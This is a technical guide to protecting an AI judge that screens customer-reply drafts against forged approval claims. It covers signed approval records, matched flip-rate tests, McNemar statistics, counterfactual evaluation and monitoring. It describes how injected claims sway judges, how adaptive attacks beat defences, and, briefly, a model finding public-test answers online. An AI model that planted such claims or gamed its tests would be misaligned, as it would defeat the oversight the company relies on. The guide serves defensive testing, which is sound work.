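Most current models fall well short of that standard on a related task. Abnormal, an e-mail security company, tested 40 models on 1,985 synthetic e-mails and counted how many attacks each model caught when 99% of its alerts were correct. *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API* reports that most caught only a small fraction, including all 34 open decision models that Abnormal ran itself. OpenAI's Decisions API, a rival to Jev, did much better. Abnormal hasn't published the data, and it modelled the e-mails on its hardest cases. But attacks are probably rarer in real mail than in the test set,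 which would make a larger share of the alerts false.

The amount of work false alarms create also depends on the gate. Programmers often mention test results and security scans, so a screen in front of a code reviewer would produce many false alarms. A reply to a customer has almost no reason to mention an internal quality score, so the screen could be much narrower. If it flagged a sentence, the program could also ask the drafting model for a new version without it. A false alarm would then require one more model call instead of three minutes of an employee's time. A code reviewer can't rewrite a programmer's submission so freely.

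### What would have stopped the false 9

The table shows what each measure would have done about the draft in the running example, with its forbidden refund promise.

| Measure | Would it have stopped the draft? |
|---|---|
| Separate minimum for the policy score | Only if the claim failed to raise that score to 7 |
| Verdict from the judge's own field | Yes if the program had misread a quoted 9, no if the judge believed the claim |
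| Removal of comments, notes and hidden text | Yes if the claim was in one of them, no if it was in the visible reply |
| Marks around the draft | Perhaps, but less often against an attacker who adapts |
| Training to rank instructions | Probably not, since the claim gives no instruction |
| Retraining on forged approvals | Perhaps, though nobody has published a test |
| A second judge that must also pass the draft | Only if the claim failed to sway it |
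| Refund check in code | Yes, provided the program noticed the promise |
| Review of uncertain verdicts | Yes if the judge was divided, no if it was confident |
| Screen for mentions of a score | Yes if it recognised the wording |

If the program also requires at least 80% of the probability to be on passing scores, the review rule would hold the earlier draft, which averaging let out when the judge put 70% of the probability on a 9. It would not hold a draft with 85% on the 9.

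The refund check is the most reliable measure in the table because it ignores the judge's score. It catches the forbidden promise but does nothing about the false approval claim. If the draft had deserved a 3 for insulting the customer, no entry in the order system could have revealed the fault, and the company would have had to rely on the judge and the measures that protect it. The company should therefore turn as many faults as it can into fixed checks, and focus on making the judge more resistant for the faults that remain.

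### Whether models should guard models

Some engineers oppose using one model to guard another. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* argues that a second model adds another component whose behaviour nobody can guarantee, and that someone who can trick the first model may be able to trick the second in the same way. The article recommends using instruction hierarchies, separating instructions from data, and limiting damage.

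Forged verdicts removed up to 29% of Jev's phishing flags. Adaptive attackers weakened every defence that depended on how the model read the text, and judges from different companies shared weaknesses. An operator therefore can't rely on an AI judge for a guarantee against false approval claims.

Karo and ToxSec (2026), in *What Jev Means for AI Agent Security*, defend a more limited role for Jev as a cheap sensor for suspicious or risky requests. They would not use it to grant permission, because it can be confidently wrong. A sensor that misses one attack in five still stops the other four, which leaves fewer for later checks to catch. An attack that fools the drafting model may also fail against the judge, since the judge answers a narrower question and can work from less outside text.

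The disagreement is about what would replace the judge. Code can check a refund against the order system, but it can't tell whether a reply is rude or misleading. People can, but reviewing 20,000 drafts a month at three minutes each would take 1,000 hours. People also become careless when they approve things repeatedly, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. A judge is a reasonable choice for customer replies, where most mistakes are easy to correct. The objection is much stronger when a pass leads directly to an action nobody can undo, such as making a large payment or deleting a database.

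A judge can also make a system less safe if the operator trusts its good record and removes other protections. Suppose the judge blocks every forbidden refund for six months, and the company drops its separate check on refunds to save on maintenance. The judge may have succeeded only because nobody had yet sent a claim good enough to fool it.

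## Checking a genuine earlier approval

Some systems have good reason to rely on an earlier evaluation. Suppose the customer-reply company splits its gate in two. A review service runs the judge during the day, and a mail service sends the approved replies the next morning. In between, the drafts wait in a shared queue that employees and several other programs can edit. The mail service has to identify the drafts that passed without relying on anything written in them.

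If the company runs both services, the mail service can look up the draft in the review service's log. The company needs a signed record when the approval has to pass through systems that other people can write to, when another company sends the mail, or when an auditor may want to check the approval without access to the log.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from data. SHA-256, a common method, turns any text into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one letter gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash is strong evidence that the text is the same.

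However, anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who edits a draft can also compute the new version's hash and put it in the record. A digital signature prevents this. The issuer keeps a private key secret and hands out a matching public key. A program uses the private key to compute a signature from a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from the private key and that the message hasn't changed since. An attacker without the private key has no practical way to produce a valid signature for a new message.

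A simpler method uses one secret key that the issuer and the checker share. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a shared key in an experiment on AI agents that pass work to one another. They later repeated all 832 checks with digital signatures and got identical results. The signature checks also correctly rejected all 900 one-byte changes and all 600 trials with the wrong key. Anyone who can check a record with a shared key can also forge one, so this method suits two services with the same owner but not two companies.

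### What the record has to contain

A signature protects only the fields in the record, so an attacker can exploit anything the issuer leaves out.

| Field | Why the mail service needs it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the exact item | Ties the approval to one e-mail |
| Judge and its version | Lets the company reject approvals from a judge that later proves faulty |
| Criteria and their version | Shows whether the judge applied the current refund policy |
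| Verdict | Lets the mail service apply the threshold itself |
| Time | Lets the mail service reject old approvals |
| Intended recipient | Keeps an approval issued for a test system out of the live one |
| Single-use number | Lets the mail service reject a second use of the same approval |

The intended recipient is the program that may act on the record, not the customer. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a proposal for supervising programming agents, has a similar rule that permission to act in a test environment doesn't extend to the live one.

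The hashed item should include the customer's address, the subject line and any attachments. Two customers might receive the same sentence about a $40 refund. If the hash covered only that sentence, an approval for one customer's e-mail would also match the other's.

Designers in other areas have chosen much the same record fields. *Who Assures the Verifier?* (2026), which tests decision rules for the European digital identity wallet, uses a record containing a hash of the input, the verdict, the verifier and policy versions, and the evaluation time.

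### Issuing and checking a record

The review service issues a record in five steps:

1. It puts the e-mail into its final form, with the footer and attachments in place and any hidden formatting removed. The judge then reads the same content that the hash will cover.
2. It runs the judge and takes the verdict from the judge's own field, as it would in a single gate.
3. Ordinary code computes the hash and fills in the other fields from the company's own data, never from the draft. It arranges them in a fixed order, because a signature check needs exactly the same bytes each time.
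4. A separate signing service signs the record. No model has access to the private key.
5. The review service saves a copy in its log and sends the record alongside the draft, in a field of its own.

The signing service is separate because, as *PCM* (2026) points out, an agent with its own key can sign a false statement. *PCM* proposes a protocol for messages between agents in which an agent's tool calls pass through a signing service it can't control, so the signature covers what the service observed, not what the agent reported. Agent software is also a poor place to keep a secret because, as *MIRROR* (2026) notes, the software's components tend to leak their context. *MIRROR* adds that issuing, storing and replacing keys is itself a burden.

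The mail service then checks the record with ordinary code, before any model reads the draft:

1. It takes the record from the separate field and holds the draft if that field is empty. It ignores anything in the draft that looks like a record.
2. It checks the signature with a public key that the company's engineers installed in advance. A key that arrives with the record proves nothing, since a forger could supply a matching pair.
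3. It checks that the owner of that key is entitled to issue this kind of approval.
4. It computes the hash of the e-mail it is about to send and compares it with the hash in the record.
5. It checks the recipient, the versions of the judge and criteria, and the age of the record.
6. It applies the threshold, which here means at least 7 on every criterion.
7. It marks the single-use number as used, unless someone has used it already, and sends exactly the e-mail it hashed.

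In the fourth step, the checker has to recompute the hash from the content to determine whether the content is genuine. This step is easy to omit because the record already contains a hash with a valid signature. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) explains that the signature authenticates only the hash.

These checks don't use a model, so persuasive wording in the draft can't affect them. If the company later adds a model that translates replies after approval, each translation is a new item and needs its own approval.

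### Three failures in the customer-reply example

Suppose the draft with the forbidden refund and the false 9 gets into the queue without passing through the review service. The field for the record is empty, so the mail service holds the draft. The customer could have written an imitation record into the original message, with a correct hash and something that looks like a signature, but the mail service doesn't check the message for records. If someone moved the imitation into the right field, the signature check would fail because the customer doesn't have the private key.

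The gate has to hold a draft whose record is missing, even when the review service has scored it. Otherwise, anyone who could edit the queue could turn a score of 3 into a pass by deleting the record.

Suppose the judge gives a 9 on every criterion to a harmless reply about a late parcel. A faulty program, or an employee with access to the queue, then attaches that reply's record to the refund draft. The signature is genuine, the scores are high and the time is recent. But the record contains the hash of the parcel reply, which doesn't match the hash of the refund draft, so the mail service holds the draft.

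In the third case, the parcel reply passes, and an hour later an employee adds a sentence promising a refund. The draft keeps its place and number in the queue, and its record is still attached, but the hash no longer matches. *Loop Engineering* applies the same rule to code, so a new version cancels the earlier approval even if the pull request keeps its name. The rule also covers the earlier example of a programmer who changed two files after a security scan.

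| What reaches the mail service | Signature | Hash | Single-use number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft without a record | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Draft with an imitation record | **Fails** | May match | May look new |
| Draft with a record from another draft | Valid | **Fails** | New or used |
| Draft edited after approval | Valid | **Fails** | New |
| Approved e-mail submitted a second time | Valid | Matches | **Fails** |

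An employee can tell a copied record from an edited draft by searching the review log for the hash in the record. If the hash belongs to a different draft, the record was copied, and if it belongs to an earlier version of the same draft, the draft was edited after approval.

Harmless changes also fail the hash check. If the mail program converts line breaks or adds a legal notice after approval, the check will hold every reply. An attacker who can edit the queue can also stop all the mail by changing one character in each draft. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, signing stopped every altered instruction from taking effect, but the agents completed none of the affected tasks.

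### Repeated use and changed circumstances

A single-use number helps only if the company keeps a lasting record of what it has already done. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) reports 10,152 test runs in which a timeout or other event interrupted an AI agent's work. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of these runs, and in 58% of those where a confirmation had gone missing. A system that tracked only the numbers rejected each old number but issued a new one whenever an agent asked for approval again.

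The same could happen to the customer-reply company. If the mail server sends a refund notice but the confirmation gets lost, the program may request a new approval and send the notice again. The review service should record which customer message each approval is for, and refuse a second approval for that message until someone has confirmed whether the first reply went out.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a design in which the program uses up the approval before it acts. If the mail service crashed between those two steps, the approved reply would go unsent and the approval could not be used again. That is usually better than sending the reply twice, but an employee has to look for unsent replies.

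An approval can also go out of date while the e-mail stays the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* gives the example of a company that approves payment of an invoice and then blocks the supplier. Checking the hash and signature would not reveal the change. The mail service should look up any refund in the order system again just before sending the e-mail. A short time limit on approvals reduces the risk further.

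*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 published security flaws in which software exceeded an approval. In five, the approval stayed in force after someone changed a script, a setting or a policy. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, and the product did more than the approval covered. The researchers selected flaws of this type, so the numbers don't show how common such flaws are.

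### What is in use and what is only a proposal

Software suppliers already exchange signed records of this kind. The in-toto project, part of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, defines a general format for claims about how software was produced, which ties each claim to an item by its hash. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of security rules that uses this format. Its version 1.2, announced in November 2025, added rules on writing and reviewing source code (SLSA, 2025).

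SLSA's verification summary is the closest existing standard to the signed approval record. In it, the issuer certifies that it checked an item against a policy and whether the item passed. The summary must identify the item, the issuer and the policy, while the time and the issuer's software version are optional. It has no field for a single-use number. Its resource field identifies where others should fetch the item, which is not quite the same as an intended recipient.

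SLSA allows extensions, so the company could add the missing fields. But SLSA also requires programs to ignore any field they don't recognise, so a standard checking tool would accept a record whose number had already been used. The company would have to write its own check for reused numbers.

Several commercial products support verification summaries. SignPath, a code-signing company, documents a command that checks the item's hash, the issuer, its public key and the resource. Gradle's *Verification Summary Predicate* describes the summaries that one of its products issues, and Oracle's *How to use Verification Summary Attestations* includes a September 2024 summary for a software package. These documents show that the tools exist, but not how many customers check the summaries. The summaries also concern software packages, not an AI judge's verdict on text. in-toto describes its framework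 as still under development.

Agent software offers less support for checking approvals. According to Chen and colleagues, the A2A protocol for communication between agents lets developers sign an agent's description but provides no way to sign messages. AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, does include signed payment mandates. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined ten systems for running agents and found none that produced an approval record an outsider could verify.

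Most of the work on signed prompts and evaluation records consists of research proposals:

- Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose prompts with a verifiable origin and a chain of hashes over the surrounding context. They report detecting every attack in their own tests with no false alarms. One of them works for a security company, and the result needs independent confirmation.
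- *A2AS* (2025) proposes attaching a hash to each prompt and checking it before the model reads the text.
- *ClaimReceipt* (2026) links signed receipts from agent evaluations in a chain and has a working reference version.
- *EIO-Agents* (2026) proposes a record that a program can recompute from the underlying evidence. When someone changed a recommendation from "block" to "pass", the check failed.
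- *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) describes research on signed approval records for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that cover both the action and the policy in force.

The customer-reply company doesn't need to wait for any of these. Hashes and signatures are standard tools, and the seven checks are ordinary code.

### When a signed verdict is wrong

A signature shows who issued a verdict and for which item, but not whether the verdict was right. If the false 9 in a draft deceives the review service's judge, the service will issue a real 9 with a valid signature. The record will then pass every check, and the mail service will send the draft.

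Chen and colleagues compared tampering after the signature with deception before it. A model listed the requirements in a user's request, and code signed the list. Other models then made a decision, which code checked against the list. In some runs, a program altered a requirement as it passed between the models. In others, the researchers added one hostile line to the request before the model made its list. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the system carried out a decision that broke the user's requirements.

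| Model | Unsigned list, altered on the way | Signed list, altered on the way | Signed list, no attack | Signed list, hostile line before signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2 | 0 | 14.6 | 37.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.0 | 0 | 11.1 | 63.9 |
| gemma-4-12b | 91.7 | 0 | 16.7 | 97.2 |

Signing stopped all the violations caused by tampering. When the hostile line came before the signature, every violation came from a list already wrong when the code signed it. The tasks were artificial, the three models were small, and the signed lists contained requirements rather than verdicts. The same weakness would still affect a judge, because the signing code can't detect the judge's mistakes.

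Checks before the signature can help, but they can also block honest requests. Chen and colleagues tested a program that refused to sign if, for example, the list left out an obligation in the request. It blocked all the violations caused by the hostile line but also refused between 11% and 46% of honest requests, depending on the model. The researchers based the program's word lists partly on the attack texts, so it would probably do worse against new attacks.

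Stronger proof of the process doesn't solve this either. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an agent and a safety filter inside a protected part of a server. The hardware signed a statement identifying the filter's code, the user's input and the agent's response. The check caught every change the researchers made to the code, the statement or the response. This setup made responses 25% to 38% slower and required a server that cost about 18 times as much per hour.

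In the same tests, the filter caught only 54% of unsafe messages. The other 46% could have carried valid proof that the filter had examined them. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

### Stolen keys and compromised issuers

The checks also assume that only the review service can produce its signature. Someone who steals the private key, or an employee who controls the review service, can approve any e-mail with any scores, and the mail service will accept the record. SLSA warns that a verification summary gives no protection against a compromised issuer, and SLSA's *verifying artifacts* lists theft of the signing key among the threats that its stricter build rules must address.

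*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes combining the record of an agent's action with a hardware statement about the machine it ran on, so that a checker can detect altered software. The checker then has to trust the hardware's maker, and the judge can still be wrong.

If the company discovers that its signing key has been stolen, it should remove the matching public key from the mail service's list and hold every draft that depends on it. It can then check past records against the review service's log. A record with a valid signature but no matching log entry is probably forged, provided the company keeps the log where someone with the stolen key can't change it. The dates in the records are not reliable evidence, because the thief can write any date into a record before signing it.

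## Testing and monitoring the gate

Published flip rates vary so widely that the customer-reply company has to measure its own. To do this, it gives the gate several versions of the same draft, each with one difference, and counts how often the decision changes. The test should cover the whole gate, with only outgoing mail switched off, because the program can misread a correct verdict.

### A matched test

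1. Collect drafts and establish the correct decision for each, for example 200 that the company should block and 200 that it should send. Two employees label each draft without seeing the judge's score, and a third settles disagreements. Close cases should stay in, since outside cues mostly affect those.
2. Make four versions of each draft. The first is plain and the second contains a false approval. The third contains neutral text of the same length, such as a sentence about opening hours. The fourth contains a false rejection, which is a claim that a reviewer gave the draft a low score. The added text goes in the same place each time.
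3. Run every version five times in random order, with the live gate's model, prompt and settings. For 400 drafts, this takes 8,000 calls to the judge.
4. Try all five kinds of false claim on the 200 bad drafts, each at the beginning, middle and end. At one run each, these 15 combinations take 3,000 calls.
5. Add honest drafts that mention a real evaluation, such as a reply that truthfully tells a customer that a manager approved the refund. Put the matching entry in a test copy of the order system, and run each draft with and without the sentence about the approval.
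6. Save the judge's full reply, the score that the program read and the final decision. Count a missing verdict separately from a low score.

Repeat runs are necessary because a judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical comparisons of chatbot answers, with the model version fixed and random variation set to zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts still flipped, depending on the judge and the set of questions. Ayyagari suspects this happens because of how cloud services group requests and spread them across machines, but did not test for the cause. He recommends at least five runs.

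Random variation at its default setting can make this worse. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority for that pair. A majority vote took 11 runs to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so an ordinary gate would probably vary less. Both studies use "flip rate" for verdict changes with no claim added, which count here as chance variation.

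Five runs per draft are enough to estimate an average over 200 drafts, but not to be sure of the verdict on any single draft. If the live gate calls the judge once per draft, the company should record the share of runs in which each draft passes. Under a majority vote, a bad draft that passes two runs in five would be recorded as rejected.

Testing 15 combinations also raises the risk of a false positive. Even if no claim had any effect, 15 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level would produce at least one apparent effect 54% of the time. The company should retest the worst combination on new drafts before drawing conclusions about it.

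### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Plain draft, run again | Chance variation |
| Plain draft and neutral text | The effect of any extra text |
| Neutral text and false approval | The effect of the claim itself |
| Neutral text and false rejection | The effect of the opposite claim |
| Honest draft with and without its true report | The cost to honest drafts |

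The false approval matters most on bad drafts, and the false rejection on good ones. If the false approval raises scores and the false rejection lowers them, the judge is probably following whatever verdict appears in the text. If both lower scores, the judge may be treating any mention of an evaluation as suspicious. A judge that ignores approvals but follows rejections won't let bad drafts through this way, but a hostile customer could use false rejections to get good replies held.

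The honest drafts show whether the gate simply blocks every mention of a review. Cloudflare's test had no such check.

Repeating a test with the answers in the same order can't replace testing them in different positions. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 on MT-Bench for agreement between repeated runs, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet it changed 19% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and 37% on a harder set of questions.

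### Flip rate and score shift

The plain and false-approval versions of the bad drafts provide the two main measures. Let $n$ be the number of drafts, $b$ the number that change from block to pass when the claim is present, and $c$ the number that change from pass to block. Let $s_i$ be the score of draft $i$ without the claim and $s_i'$ its score with the claim. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b + c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{score shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i' - s_i)$$

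Suppose the company runs each version of its 200 bad drafts once, with these results:

| | Pass with the claim | Blocked with the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass when plain | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Blocked when plain | 24 | 168 | 192 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The flip rate is 26 out of 200, or 13%. Only the 24 changes to a pass help an attacker, so the earlier estimate of how many bad drafts get through should use 12%. If 200 bad drafts a month carry a forged approval, the company should expect to send about 24 of them because of the claim. A sample of this size leaves the true rate uncertain, roughly between 8% and 17%, or 16 to 34 drafts a month.

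Comparing only the total pass rates would understate the effect. The pass rate rises 11 percentage points, from 4% to 15%, but this is a net change in which the two drafts that changed to a block cancel two of the 24 that changed to a pass.

The score shift can give a warning before any decision changes. If the claim raised the score from 3 to 5 on all 168 drafts that stayed blocked, none of them would count as a flip. But a slightly stronger claim, or a lower threshold, could let many of them through.

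McNemar's test estimates whether chance could explain the difference. It uses only the drafts whose decision changed, because the 174 others provide no evidence about the direction of the effect. If the claim had no effect, each of the 26 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, so the company would expect about 13 in each direction. It found 24 and 2. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(24 - 2)^2}{24 + 2} = \frac{484}{26} \approx 18.6$$

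If the claim had no effect, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 18.6 or more would occur about once in 60,000 tests. The difference between the two versions is therefore almost certainly real.

The rise may still have little to do with the claim of approval. If 28 of the drafts passed with neutral text of the same length, extra text of any kind would explain most of the rise. The company should run the same test on the neutral and false-approval versions before it attributes the rise to the claim.

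The choice of formula matters when few decisions change. Suppose five drafts change to a pass and none to a block. The "exact" version of McNemar's test gives a probability of 6.3%, just above the usual 5% limit, while the "mid-p" version gives 3.1%. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares five versions in 9,595 scenarios. It recommends the mid-p version and advises against the exact one, which misses too many real effects. It also accepts the plain formula above if the user can tolerate slightly too many false positives.

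### No flips and repeated attempts

A test with no flips doesn't prove that the flip rate is zero. If the true rate is $f$, the probability of seeing no flips in $n$ independent trials is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $f$ gives the highest rate that is still plausible, about $3/n$. Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from such a trial that the treatment can't cause one.

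For 200 drafts, the limit is 3/200, or 1.5%. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts at that rate succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^{50} \approx 0.53$$

Even if none of the 200 drafts produces a flip, an attacker who makes 50 attempts could still have about a 50% chance of getting past the gate. The flip rate has to be about 0.1% or less to bring that chance below 5%, and the company would need to test about 3,000 different drafts without a flip to support that claim. Running the same 200 drafts 15 times also gives 3,000 results, but they are not independent and provide little information about other drafts.

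Success on repeated attempts also varies by target. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an AI agent that ran on a 2024 version of Claude. The testers used hidden commands to try to make the agent carry out five harmful tasks, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each independent attempt had a 57% chance of success on every task, nearly all the tasks would have succeeded within 25 attempts. At least one task must therefore have remained difficult despite repeated attempts, which the average doesn't show.

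The company should therefore report results separately for each kind of fault, such as forbidden refunds, wrong delivery dates and rude replies. It can also measure directly how often repeated attempts succeed. A tester takes 20 bad drafts, makes up to 50 different attempts with each, and reports how many drafts passed at least once. This is slower than using the formula, but it doesn't assume that the attempts are independent.

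### Judging against a false answer

Some gates can run a similar check on live submissions. Liu, Kondo and colleagues proposed one in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (July 2025), for judges that mark answers against a known correct one. The judge marks each submission twice, first against the correct answer and then against a deliberately false one. An honest answer should match only the first, so a submission that the judge accepts both times is suspect.

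The method targets what the researchers call a blind attack, in which someone who doesn't know the answer writes a submission to make the judge accept it anyway. In their notation,

$$\text{EvalLLM}(q, \hat{a}, a) \perp a \mid q, \hat{a}$$

where $q$ is the question, $\hat{a}$ the submission and $a$ the correct answer. The formula means that, for a given question and submission, the verdict doesn't depend on the correct answer. The second evaluation tests this by changing the answer and leaving the submission alone.

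| Against the correct answer | Against the false answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | Correct |
| Accepted | Accepted | Suspected attack |
| Rejected | Not needed | Wrong |

Suppose the question is which city hosted the 2002 Winter Olympics, and the judge evaluates each submission twice, first against the correct answer and then against a false one, "penguin". A student who writes "Salt Lake City" should pass the first evaluation and fail the second, while one who writes "Denver" should fail the first. If the judge also accepts a submission when told the answer is "penguin", that submission must have passed for some reason other than being correct.

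The researchers took 100 questions from each of six public sets, covering mathematics, general knowledge, reading and common misconceptions. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, a plausible wrong answer and an attack, so each of the seven judges received 1,800 submissions. Early trials suggested that modern models were fairly resistant to direct commands, so each attack was a reworded copy of the question instead. The table shows how many of the 600 attacks and 600 correct answers each judge accepted.

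| Judge | Attacks accepted, one evaluation | Attacks accepted, both evaluations used | Correct answers accepted, one evaluation | Correct answers accepted, both evaluations used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 | 1 | 591 | 591 |
| GPT-4o | 575 | 2 | 587 | 568 |
| GPT-4o mini | 589 | 1 | 586 | 571 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 371 | 127 | 541 | 524 |
| Gemma 12B | 481 | 15 | 585 | 555 |
| Mistral 7B | 466 | 265 | 534 | 454 |
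| Llama 3.1 8B | 523 | 33 | 536 | 121 |

For the three strongest judges, the second evaluation stopped almost every attack and wrongly flagged few correct answers. With o1, the share of all 1,800 submissions that received the right decision rose from 66% to 99%. The second evaluation worked badly with some weaker judges. Llama accepted few attacks, but it also flagged 375 of the 600 correct answers as suspect. The researchers explain that weaker models don't reliably follow the instruction to treat a false answer as true. A model that relies on its own knowledge instead will accept an honest answer both times, which causes the answer to be flagged.

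The wording of the prompts probably contributed to these results. The first prompt told the judge to accept a submission that fitted the question, which a reworded question does. The second explicitly told it to accept a rewording of the question, so it partly tested for this one attack directly. The second evaluation therefore changed the instructions as well as the reference answer, and the study doesn't show how well the method works against attacks that the prompt doesn't describe.

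Nobody has published a test of the method on forged approvals. The method should catch a claim strong enough to make the judge ignore the reference answer. It would probably miss a claim that only changes the verdict in close cases, because the judge would accept a nearly correct answer against the true reference and still reject it against "penguin". The gate would then record the submission as correct. This could be a serious gap, since close cases are the most vulnerable to false claims.

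The main overhead is a second call to the judge for every submission that passes the first evaluation. Someone also has to generate the false answers in advance. A false answer that overlaps with the true one can make an honest submission look suspect, so the researchers suggest using several false answers and combining the results, which adds calls. False alarms also need review. GPT-4o flagged 19 of the 600 correct answers, and at that rate an exam with 10,000 correct answers would produce about 320 false alarms.

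The method doesn't fit tasks without a known correct answer, such as judging tone, grading an essay on its style or choosing the better of two replies. The customer-reply company could try a version of it on its policy score by also judging each draft against a false policy. The false policy would have to forbid something the draft does. Otherwise a reply about a late parcel, which agrees with almost any refund policy, would pass both times without any attack. The company would need to test whether a program can write such policies reliably.

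### What to log

A test shows only how the gate behaved on the day it was run. To notice later changes, the company needs to log every decision along with the exact input to the judge, the judge's full reply, the score the program read and the threshold. Each entry should also identify the sender and the versions of the model, prompt and criteria. Customer messages contain personal data, so the company should limit who can read the log and how long it keeps the text.

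The model version should have its own field because a supplier can change or withdraw a model. Ayyagari requested his judges by general names instead of dated versions, so he checked that the version the service reported stayed the same. An older Gemini model he had planned to include became unavailable on the platform during the study.

The company should also track the share of missing verdicts. In one of Ayyagari's early trials, the program could not read about 24% of the verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had answered in free text. He then switched to a fixed answer format. In a live gate, a sudden rise in unreadable verdicts could mean the supplier has changed the model or someone is sending text that disrupts its answers.

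Some attacks are visible only across many log entries. One customer's messages might lead to a series of similar drafts, each with a different claim of approval. Each blocked draft looks like a success by itself, but the series shows someone searching for wording that gets past the gate. The company can also compare the pass rate of drafts that mention an evaluation with that of other drafts, and investigate if the gap suddenly widens.

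### Human review of drafts that passed

The log can't show which passes were mistakes, so employees have to read some of the replies that the gate sent. This is necessary even if the judge scores consistently, because consistent scores can still differ from human ones. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score in repeated evaluations 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, but its scores agreed less well with human raters' scores than Qwen's did. On mathematics, the correlation between LLaMA's scores and the human ones was 0.03, where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect correlation.

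A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the rate of ordinary mistakes but is poor at finding rare attacks. Suppose 16,000 of the company's 20,000 monthly drafts pass, including the 24 bad ones from the worked example. If employees review 300 random passes, which takes 15 hours at three minutes each, they have about a 36% chance of finding any of the 24. The company should also review every pass in which the draft or the customer's message mentions a score, a review or an approval. If there are 200 of these, reviewing them takes another 10 hours.

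Reviewers should decide before they see the judge's score, so that it doesn't sway them. They should also check any claimed approval against the company's records. A smaller sample of blocked drafts would show whether the gate is blocking honest replies.

### When to retest

The company should repeat the full test whenever it changes the model, prompt, criteria, threshold or program that reads the verdict. When Yagubyan gave the judges a reworded prompt with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases he tested. The company should also repeat the test when it adds a new source of text, such as attachments or web pages, or finds a forged approval in live traffic.

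A supplier may change a model without telling its customers, so the company should run a small fixed test set every day. Judging 50 bad drafts, each with and without a false approval, takes 100 calls. If the false approval normally changes about six verdicts from fail to pass and one day it changes 15, something has probably changed. To compare an old judge with a new one, the company can run both on the same drafts and apply McNemar's test to the drafts on which they disagree.

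A fixed test set gradually loses its value as a security test. The company's engineers may adjust the prompt until it passes those drafts, or the supplier may train a new model on a public test set. The clearest sign of this is a judge that resists every old claim but not newly written ones. Another is a failure that returns when someone slightly rewords an old test item. It's also suspicious if the judge's justification contains details of a test item that were not in its input, or if employees keep finding forged approvals among the sampled passes while the test still shows no flips.

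New attacks can succeed far more often than known ones. CAISI first tried known attacks on its Claude agent, and the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on one set of tasks and testing them on another. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings not used in their development.

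A model with web access can also look up solutions to public tests. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task from a public set of 40 cybersecurity challenges by finding a solution online. A judge without web access can't do this, but the company should still keep its own test drafts private.

The company can keep the old drafts to check that earlier weaknesses haven't returned, and add new drafts from recent traffic at each full test. Someone who didn't write the judge's prompt should study how the current judge responds, then write the new false claims of approval. The company should hide part of the set from the engineers until they have finished changing the prompt. Once the engineers have used the hidden drafts to improve the prompt, the company needs new hidden drafts for the next test.
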